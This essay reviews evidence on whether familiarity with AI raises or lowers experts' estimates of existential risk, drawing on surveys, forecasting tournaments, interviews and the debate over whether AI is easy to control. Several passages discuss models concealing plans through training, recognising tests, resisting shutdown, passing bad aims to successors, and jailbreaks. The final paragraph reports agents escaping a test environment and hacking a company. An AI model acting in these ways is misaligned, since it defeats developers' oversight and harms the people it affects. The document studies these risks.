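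In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL team wrote that the answers were valuable for showing how people close to the technology see its risks, not for making predictions. That fairly describes what the question measured. But the subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", goes too far, because the question allowed only one worry and people can have several.

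The response rate was lower than in the AI Impacts survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. About 5.3% finished, and the team analysed answers from 4.3% after excluding a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts criticised this and the lack of any reported effort to measure how non-respondents differed. The UCL team acknowledged that respondents were unlikely to be perfectly representative. Still, if people whose greatest worry was existential risk had been only half as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be less than 7%.

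About half of the respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI with abilities as broad as a human's, is inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who agreed were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. We can't tell whether the people who wanted speed were the same ones who worried most about existential risk or alignment.

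### Whether distance lends enchantment

O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that their results supported the idea Harry Collins called "distance lends enchantment", that people far from scientific work are more certain about it than those close to it. They wrote that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it than the public debate suggests.

Their survey found a wide variety of worries, but that is weak evidence that individual researchers are uncertain. If half of all researchers were sure that AI was safe and the other half were sure that it would kill everyone, opinions would vary widely but nobody would be uncertain. The AI Impacts survey is better evidence, since nearly two-thirds of its respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

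The UCL team also didn't compare how close each respondent was to the technology with how certain they were. MacKenzie's curve suggests that certainty would be greatest among people who are committed to the technology but don't do the research themselves, such as executives and investors. A survey of researchers can't show how certain those people are.

The team compared researchers with the British public, and the researchers were far more positive about AI. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw them as roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. In an official British survey from 2023, 28% of the public saw more risks. More than a third of the public did not believe that AI would have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers. The public was also less certain about what companies may use to train AI, with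 25% saying they didn't know, compared with 5% of researchers.

Researchers and the public agreed more closely about harms. Both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime from a list of possible negative effects. Much of the gap between them was therefore about benefits. Someone who sees more benefits can think AI is worthwhile without thinking it is less dangerous. This fits another survey that O'Donovan and colleagues describe, in which Bao and colleagues found that 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public.

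In the UCL survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name exaggerated claims about AI as their greatest worry (7% versus 4%), so they were not simply more enthusiastic. Either difference could be due to greater involvement or to people's reasons for choosing a company job.

People who have used AI only lightly may be less concerned about it than people who study it professionally. Grace and colleagues describe a 2023 poll of American voters in which the third who had tried AI were generally less concerned than the rest. The AI researchers in their own survey were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it. But the two surveys used different questions, and voters who tried AI early may have been less worried about it to begin with.

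### Support for slowing down

In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

This looks like a large change from 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked researchers which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. However, that question was about progress worldwide and did not include stopping as an option, and different people answered the two surveys. Some of the apparent change may therefore come from differences in wording and respondents.

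Support for slowing down is also a poor substitute for a risk estimate. A researcher who thinks extinction almost impossible might want a slowdown because of unemployment, while one who thinks extinction quite likely might oppose it because less careful developers would take the lead. Related judgements also diverged in the 2023 survey. Most respondents thought that the difficulty of making AI do what people really want was a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

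### AI safety specialists

Few of the researchers in these surveys specialise in safety, so their answers are weak evidence of what people whose main work is preventing severe harm from advanced AI think. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. This is the older survey whose medians were lower than what Herd described.

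Both questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be drastically lower than it could have been. The cause was too little technical research on AI safety in the first question, and AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended in the second. The median answers were 20% and 30% respectively.

These figures are several times higher than the 5% and 10% from AI researchers in general, but the questions differ. Bensinger asked about a broader outcome than extinction or disempowerment, since a drastic loss of value could include a future in which humanity survives but never achieves much of what it could have. But he asked about a narrower set of causes, which leaves out disasters in which AI does exactly what a malicious person wants. Nobody has put both sets of questions to the same people, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the wording.

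Specialists gave much lower answers to a narrower question. Grace and colleagues summarise a 2022 forecasting study by Karger and colleagues, in which participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk, 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters. The gap between the specialists and the AI experts is small and, with so few people, could easily be due to chance. The specialists studied existential risk in general, and people who work only on AI might have given higher estimates.

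Arepo's objection that frightened people are more likely to take up alignment also applies to Bensinger's group. Bensinger separately advised caution because people's views might have affected whether they replied.

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, comes closer to testing whether people who know more about the hazards are more concerned. Field asked the experts how familiar they were with AI safety concepts and what they thought of the arguments. Most (78%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

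One explanation is that people who haven't come across the arguments underestimate the danger. Instrumental convergence, for example, is a reason to expect that an AI system could resist control even if nobody designed it to, and someone who has never considered it may be missing an important reason for concern. If this explanation is right, Field's result is a learning effect and supports Herd's claim.

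But knowing the term "instrumental convergence" may reflect a person's community more than their understanding. The term is common in the writing of people who worry about AI and rare in ordinary machine learning papers. An engineer could understand that a system might resist being switched off without knowing the name for it. People who are already worried are also more likely to read the literature where the term appears, just as people with individualistic values were more likely to have learned about nanotechnology.

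Whether people who know more appear more or less worried can depend on the questions used to test their knowledge. People who did well on the radiation test, where the correct answers were reassuring, worried less about nuclear waste. Field asked about concepts from the literature on AI risk, and people who recognised them worried more. A fairer test of hazard knowledge would also include the best objections to those concepts, and would ask people to explain the ideas instead of recognising their names.

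## Tests of whether argument and study change estimates of AI risk

Field questioned each expert only once, so his survey can't separate learning from selection. Three projects came closer by asking the same people for their estimates before and after they heard the arguments. Two lasted weeks or months and changed few minds. But more than a third of respondents changed their answers after an hour-long event at Harvard.

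### A tournament of persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction so that the two groups would converge on good estimates.

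The superforecasters had earned that title by forecasting subjects other than AI risk. Most superforecasters on a later panel run by the institute had finished a year of a geopolitical forecasting contest in the top 2%, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

Participants first made their forecasts alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) recounts that they then discussed them online with people of their own type, before each group of superforecasters merged with a group of experts, debated again and submitted new forecasts. Prizes went to people whose written arguments made others more accurate. The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts about that year, so it used "reciprocal scoring" on long-range questions. Each person also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored higher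 the closer they came.

Rose Hadshar and the institute published the median forecasts for AI. They counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

| AI causes extinction by | Superforecasters (88) | AI experts (29) | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The groups also disagreed about a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts gave this a 12% chance by 2100, and the superforecasters gave it about 2%.

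The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, reported that neither side had materially changed the other's views. The superforecasters spent months in discussion, partly with people more worried than they were, and their median estimate still ended below 1%. This fits poorly with the view of Herd, who gives forecasters little weight because he thinks they haven't studied the question and expects estimates to rise when people do. However, AI was only one of several subjects, so some superforecasters may have spent few hours on it.

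The superforecasters considered AI important despite their low estimates of its risk. When the institute asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent catastrophes, each group gave AI the largest share.

### Why so few people moved

Karger and colleagues thought this stubbornness was easier to explain if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views than if they were weighing the evidence methodically. Looking for confirmation is easier when no outcome will prove anyone wrong for decades. In support, they reported that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

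That evidence concerns only the people worried about AI. The superforecasters didn't change their estimates either, and they may have had the same bias or heard nothing they found persuasive.

Some participants blamed the format. In the comments under the institute's announcement, one said they had had many conversations that changed both people's beliefs, but doubted that any were in a comment thread. Another said that feedback often took more than a week, by which time the details were hard to remember, and that most of their dozen teammates were anonymous. Someone else wondered whether strong team identities had made people more stubborn.

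Participants also complained about each other's knowledge. One, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, thought most of the people worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially and hadn't engaged with serious criticism of their views. The commenter called this the reverse of a complaint by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who also took part. If both were right, months of discussion had not led participants to study the subject much.

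The experts were also an unusual group. The tournament's team, led by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, advertised for participants on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI a leading threat. About 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The difference between 3% and 0.38% may therefore partly reflect who signed up.

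Then 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A commenter suggested that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers are probably more open than their colleagues to unusual ideas, including extinction by AI. The institute did not claim that its experts represented their fields.

People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. This could come from a general sense of how fragile the world is, which people probably had before they joined. Knowledge of how neural networks work can't easily explain the pattern.

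### Eight weeks with the other side

Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and a single subject. They recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism had recommended them. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts.

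For eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. Each estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover for at least a million years.

| Group | Median hours spent | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
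| Sceptics | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 31 | 25% | 20% |

The difference between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Arguments don't account for all of that drop. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had been paying more attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. They would have learned this from the news without joining the project.

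Part of the movement may also have been a statistical effect. The researchers chose people for their extreme estimates, and people chosen this way tend to give less extreme estimates when asked again, even if they have learned nothing. Both medians did become less extreme. A comparison group that answered twice without discussion would have shown how much change to expect anyway.

The project weakened the explanation that sceptics give low estimates because they have never properly heard the case for worry. That was not true of these sceptics. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, and the sceptics put in more than twice as many hours as the concerned group. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have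 brought agreement. But nobody spent that long, so there is no evidence that it wouldn't have, either. Eighty hours is two weeks of full-time work, and alignment researchers spend years on the subject.

The two sides had also started very far apart. To move from 0.1% to 25%, a sceptic would need evidence more than 300 times as likely to turn up in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Verbal arguments are seldom that strong, especially for someone who distrusts this kind of argument, as many of the sceptics did.

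### What they still disagreed about

The two groups agreed on more than their headline estimates suggest. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans by 2100 at the thinking required in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. They also gave similar estimates of the chance that at least one of several very bad outcomes, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being, would happen within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

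The groups mostly disagreed about how soon things would go wrong. When asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. The sceptics also expected that killing everyone would be harder for an AI and that society would respond better to the danger. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

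The two groups' answers reflected different habits of thought. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. Technical knowledge of neural networks wouldn't settle which starting point is better.

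The researchers then looked for possible events before 2030 that ought to change people's minds. One of the best was that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger said that such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to about 1%, but that the sceptics gave it only about a 1% chance of happening.

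A person's current estimate should equal the average of what they might believe later, weighted by likelihood. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and sees a 1% chance of raising that estimate to 1% must therefore expect it to fall to about 0.09% in the other 99% of cases, so they can't expect to learn much by waiting. For a typical pair drawn from the two groups, the researchers calculated that the answer to the METR question would narrow the disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 by 2030.

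Another informative question was whether participants' own peers would change their minds. The researchers thought people would mainly take such a change as a sign of new evidence, though some might just follow their friends. Either way, a community whose members all wait for one another to change their minds could be slow to correct a mistake.

### An hour at Harvard

Newcomers to the subject behaved differently. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and one of the best-known advocates of a very high estimate, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

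Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment by choosing one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. The question came from the AI Impacts survey, but Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the answers of 89 who completed both surveys.

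| How much they had heard about the arguments | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Altogether, 29 people moved up and 6 moved down. The median went from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares describe as a rise from 50% to 70%. This overstates the effect, because the median could only jump from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

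There was no control group. Careless answers would have moved down about as often as up, so carelessness doesn't explain why 29 people moved up and only 6 moved down. But some may have felt they ought to give a higher answer after hearing a speaker argue for one. The survey was anonymous, which would reduce that pressure but not remove it. A second audience, randomly assigned to hear a good speaker argue that AI is safe, would have helped to show whether the content mattered. That talk might well have moved newcomers just as far in the other direction.

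The pattern across the rows is what we would expect if people learn from arguments they haven't heard before, since someone who has read a lot about AI risk hears little new in a 13-minute talk. However, the survey asked about familiarity only after the event. People who found the talk surprising might have decided they had known less than they thought, and this alone would make large changes more common among those who called themselves newcomers.

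The ten self-described experts are too few to support any conclusion. Eight didn't change their answers, and two lowered theirs. If those two had each been equally likely to go up or down, both would have gone down a quarter of the time. Kestin and Soares suggest that people who had thought hard about AI may have been more convinced by Kestin's counterarguments, such as the idea that AI trained on human writing may understand human values better. That is possible, but two people are too few to show it.

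Everyone in the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Even before it began, their mean estimate was about three times that of the AI researchers who answered the original question. Familiarity was not significantly related to how worried people were before the talk, which does not support the belief that study makes people pessimistic. But newcomers who aren't worried about AI probably don't attend such talks, so the result is weak evidence about newcomers in general.

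Soares and Kestin studied an event at which Soares was the speaker and Kestin the moderator. They disclosed this, published the survey questions and discussed most of these weaknesses. Still, Soares has spent years trying to persuade people that the danger is great, and an independent researcher might have been slower to interpret the changes as evidence of "belief updating". Part of the evidence for that interpretation was that people became surer of their answers, especially people who had heard only a little about the subject before, but an hour of argument can make someone more confident without making them more accurate.

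### Forecasters' record on AI progress

Argument didn't settle which group was right, so the next step is to compare how well each has predicted AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 2022 tournament on the 38 of its 172 questions whose answers were known by then. Four of the outcomes concerned AI's abilities. The table shows how likely each group had considered the actual result.

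| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the superforecasters were further off. This supports Herd's doubts about deferring to them, at least on that question.

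But the experts did worse on green technology, where progress was slow and they had expected it to be faster than the superforecasters had. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts were also further off than superforecasters on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Their better forecasts about AI could therefore come from a habit of expecting technology to advance quickly rather than from special insight into AI.

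The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue.

Superforecasters have since moved closer to experts on how important AI will be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compared the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in the summer of 2025 with those they gave in April and May 2026. The institute asked them how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half of the gap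 between them.

Nine months of AI progress seem to have moved the superforecasters towards the experts on this question, although months of argument in 2022 did not bring them closer to the experts on extinction. This fits what the sceptics in the 2023 project said, that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory.

By 2026 the superforecasters even expected some AI advances sooner than the experts did. Their median date for AI that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, assuming it arrives this century, was 2047, compared with the experts' 2050. But more of them also thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years (about 70%, compared with 58% of the experts).

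Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed a wider range of forecasts made over the previous 18 months. Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to the institute's panel, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. For example, in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

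Todd included his own mistakes. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He had also given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem by the end of 2027. But he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Forecasters could greatly underestimate how fast AI would improve and still be right about how quickly it would change daily life.

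Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey in which the median forecast for AI's score on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%. Respondents were also fairly close on two of the other tests, but they underestimated AI's score on a test of hacking skills by 20 percentage points.

Some of the people who expected rapid change made the opposite mistake and overestimated its pace. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI advancing to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. Todd still ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

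### From AI progress to extinction

The 2022 tournament gives little reason to think that people who foresaw fast progress should also be trusted about extinction. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

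Short-range questions are also a poor way to judge between the two sides, because both often gave similar answers. In the tournament, the people most and least concerned about AI agreed to a surprising extent about 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people make the same prediction for 2025 and different ones for 2100, the 2025 result can't favour either of them.

An extinction estimate also has at least two parts, the chance that very capable AI arrives in time and the chance that it causes extinction if it does. A record of predicting test scores is relevant mainly to the first. In the 2023 project, the two sides nearly agreed on that part, with the sceptics at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. If all the risk comes from AI that capable, the sceptics' overall estimate of 0.12% implies roughly a 0.13% chance of catastrophe once it exists, and the concerned group's 20% implies about 23%.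 Becoming certain that such AI was coming would therefore raise the sceptics' overall estimate only from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

In a survey after the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters who answered gave a median probability of 0.225% for human extinction from AI by 2100. When told to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, they gave a median of 1%. Their forecasts of slow AI progress therefore probably lowered their estimates of extinction. But the experts' median rose from 2% to 6% under the same assumption, so most of the disagreement remained.

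Progress might still matter by bringing the danger sooner. The sceptics of 2023 did not expect AI to displace humans as the main force in the world until 2450, but superforecasters have a record of underestimating AI, which is a reason to doubt that date. If it happened centuries earlier, much of the danger the sceptics expected over the next thousand years might fall in this century. Benchmark scores can't show how much, since that depends on what AI systems do with their abilities and how people respond.

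Researchers have looked for other signs of who is reliable, with conflicting results. In the tournament, people who were better at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of extinction. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that several forecasters with outstanding records in another contest gave higher estimates for AI than the average superforecaster. The commenter acknowledged that the sample was tiny and the selection might be biased.

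Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting contests are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good proxies are hard to find. Even the final outcome may not help much in judging whose estimate was better. Suppose someone in 2022 thought the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% were equally likely to be the right estimate of the risk by 2100. If AI has not caused extinction by then, that person should raise their confidence in the superforecasters' figure from 50% to only 50.7%.

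## People who build frontier AI systems

If working with a technology makes people optimistic about it, the effect should be strongest at frontier labs. Researchers there watch models fail and improve every day, often months before the public can use them, and many have a financial stake in the next model. The surveys of AI researchers don't isolate this group, so the best evidence comes from a small set of interviews and employees who chose to speak publicly.

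### Interviews with 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about the prospect of AI doing AI research. One possible result is an intelligence explosion, in which each AI system designs a better successor and progress accelerates until it no longer needs people. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics, three worked at other companies and two worked at non-profits.

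Twenty of the 25 participants put automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The paper doesn't give the number of lab researchers among the 20. At least two of the seven must have been in that group, because only five participants fell outside it. The number was probably well above two, because the participants who expressed little concern were largely academics.

This was a ranking rather than an estimate of probability, and extinction wasn't the most common worry. In 18 interviews, people said automated research would amplify AI's other dangers, and in 17 they feared it would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Six mentioned the power it would give to whoever achieved it first, and six mentioned the loss of jobs or relevance, including their own.

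Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14% agreed to take part. Seven participants had written papers on subjects such as self-improving AI, eight came from related conference workshops, and ten came through recommendations or contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. The researchers sought out dissenters, but people with no interest in self-improving AI had little reason to spend an hour discussing it.

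The interview plan put the question comparing this risk with others after ten questions mostly about automated research, and that order may have made the risk seem more important. Field alone identified the themes in the interviews, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sorted people's positions for the charts. The team didn't measure whether a second person would have classified the answers the same way.

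### What lab staff and academics disagreed about

Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path from current methods to automated research, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. People at labs discussed self-improving AI regularly, with encouragement from their leaders. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about it, and another said academics who raise the subject risk being dismissed as crackpots.

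*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) lists three explanations that interviewees gave for the divide. The first is a selection effect, in which believers in the technology leave universities for labs. The second is a learning effect, in which lab researchers have watched their own models exceed expectations. The third is that labs answer to investors and have a strong incentive to exaggerate, which could lead to motivated reasoning among staff as well as deliberate hype. The interviews can't show how much each contributed.

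All three explain why lab staff expect faster progress, but not whether they expect it to end well. Field treats these as separate questions, distinguishing believers from sceptics on whether AI could recursively improve itself past humans, and optimists from pessimists on whether the result would be good. Pessimists argued that companies will have a reason to remove people from research once it goes better without human oversight. Optimists thought people could still set the goals and share in the benefits.

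The word "optimist" can obscure this distinction. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses "technology pessimists" for people who think artificial general intelligence is impossible, although they have the least reason to fear it. In the interviews, lab researchers were more optimistic in Clark's sense than academics were, but they do not seem to have been less worried. They were also more certain of the path ahead, whereas MacKenzie's certainty trough predicts more doubt among the people doing the research.

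The pattern had exceptions. One lab researcher expected gradual change rather than a sudden breakthrough, and the four people who had left labs had mixed views about how clear the path was.

### The case for optimism from working with models

Working with models can also reduce fear. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, hands-on research with language models made Quintin Pope less apprehensive about AI. In *AI is easy to control*, an essay published in late 2023, Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Pope was a graduate student at Oregon State, and Belrose worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Neither was at a frontier lab, but both trained and examined neural networks.

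Pope and Belrose begin their argument with the control that developers have over a neural network. The network consists largely of numbers, and its developers can read and change every one of them. During training, a procedure called gradient descent calculates how a small change to each number would affect the model's performance, then adjusts them all to improve it. Parents and teachers can't do anything like this to a child's brain. They can only set an example, reward and punish, yet most children grow up reasonably kind. Pope and Belrose thought developers should do better than parents and teachers because they have much better tools.

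Developers also choose everything a model reads in training. They can test it in millions of situations and reset its memory after each one, so that it can't adapt to the tests. Pope and Belrose argued that training would even work against a model that was secretly planning to kill people, because the parts of the network that did the planning would not improve its performance, and gradient descent would repurpose them to do so.

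Pope and Belrose also argue that language models learn human concepts from the enormous amount of human writing they train on. That writing is full of moral judgements, so Pope and Belrose expected that models would easily learn and act on human values, long before any model could destroy civilisation.

Pope also uses this argument against a common comparison between training and evolution. In that comparison, natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, but people now use contraception, so selection failed to make them aim for many descendants. Pope replied that early humans had no concept of genetic success, so evolution couldn't reward them for pursuing it, whereas a language model has concepts of honesty and kindness, and developers can reward it for acting on them.

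Finally, they argued that developers can correct failures by finding bad behaviour, retraining the model and testing it again, and that each well-controlled model can help developers control the next. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Belrose warned that a pause would harm alignment research by limiting researchers to testing their ideas on GPT-4-level or weaker models.

Pope also counted "jailbreaks", prompts that get a chatbot to break its developer's rules, as evidence of control, because the model is following the user's instructions. This is the weakest part of the argument, since a model that follows whoever gave it the latest clever instruction may be controllable in principle but isn't under its developer's control.

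The 1% figure also leaves out deliberate misuse, as Belrose pointed out in a reply to a critic. Earlier in 2023, Pope had put the chance of "doom" at about 5%. The two figures may cover different outcomes, so they don't show that Pope became more optimistic that year.

Open Philanthropy, which took the danger seriously, nevertheless awarded Pope $50,000 in September 2023 for an essay arguing against the idea that AI would suddenly become far more capable and abandon human values. Open Philanthropy also funded the eight-week project with concerned and sceptical forecasters.

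### Whether today's models show how later ones will behave

Pope and Belrose had the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for good judgement, since a researcher who changes a model's training can soon see how its behaviour changes. But this feedback comes only from existing models, and critics of Pope and Belrose mostly disputed whether what the two learned from it applies to much more capable ones.

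Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* that much of Pope and Belrose's essay would not apply to AI trained in a substantially different way. Byrnes expects powerful AI to learn continuously, as people do. Ten minutes of thinking about a hard problem can change a person's brain, even if they see nothing new. Even if developers controlled everything such an AI read, they would have less control over what it learned. They would also learn less from testing it and then resetting its memory, because the system would keep changing afterwards.

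Belrose denied that the argument depended on language models, writing that it should hold wherever developers can adjust a system's internals directly. Belrose also wrote that developers can let an AI keep learning during tests to see what happens. Byrnes accepted that many of the optimistic claims would be plausible if future AI were trained like current models, though he found some pessimistic ones plausible too.

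Byrnes also argued that an easy technical solution wouldn't be enough, because people might not use it. Someone trying to make money, win a war or see what happens might build an AI that single-mindedly pursues a goal. Belrose expected well-behaved AI systems to keep the dangerous ones in check, much as societies mostly restrain violent people. Experience training models helps little in deciding between these views, because they are about how people and institutions will behave.

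Nate Soares made a different objection in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, arguing that an AI can understand what people want without caring about it, just as someone can understand a religion without believing in it. He added that developers can normally correct a model's mistake by marking the answer as bad and retraining, but could not do so after a mistake that killed them.

Good behaviour in training can't show whether a model has good values. One model might behave well because it has them, and another because it predicts that developers will change it if it doesn't. If their behaviour is identical, their scores will be too, and gradient descent won't favour the first. Training would then preserve a secret plan if that plan caused the good behaviour. Optimists answer that developers can also inspect a model's internals and its written reasoning, but this only works if their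 methods reliably detect such a plan.

In a LessWrong debate, an Anthropic researcher agreed that current models are quite well aligned, but worried that a model with bad aims, even one unable to take over the world, could help design its successor and give it the same aims. The researcher also thought the gap in ability between successive models was growing, which would make it harder to use each model to supervise the next.

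Another participant replied that this depends on how progress is measured. The length of tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, but ratings based on benchmark results have risen in roughly a straight line. If the steps between models are small and steady, experience with one model is a better guide to the next.

Clark and Pope drew opposite lessons over much the same years. In *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) recalls calling Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, many times to say he was worried that Amodei kept being right about how fast AI would advance. Clark was also disturbed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool. A model that recognises its own situation might also recognise when it is being tested, which would make its good behaviour in tests less informative.

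Pope and Clark both describe learning from close contact with the technology, but Pope was reassured by how training shapes a model, while Clark was alarmed by how quickly models improved. Both accounts are recollections by people who were already arguing publicly for their views, so they are weaker evidence than estimates recorded before and after that contact would be.

### The warnings of September 2026

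In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both sides of the argument about control can cite the incident, because training had not prevented the agents from doing something their developers didn't want, but people were able to respond, and OpenAI paused some of its development.

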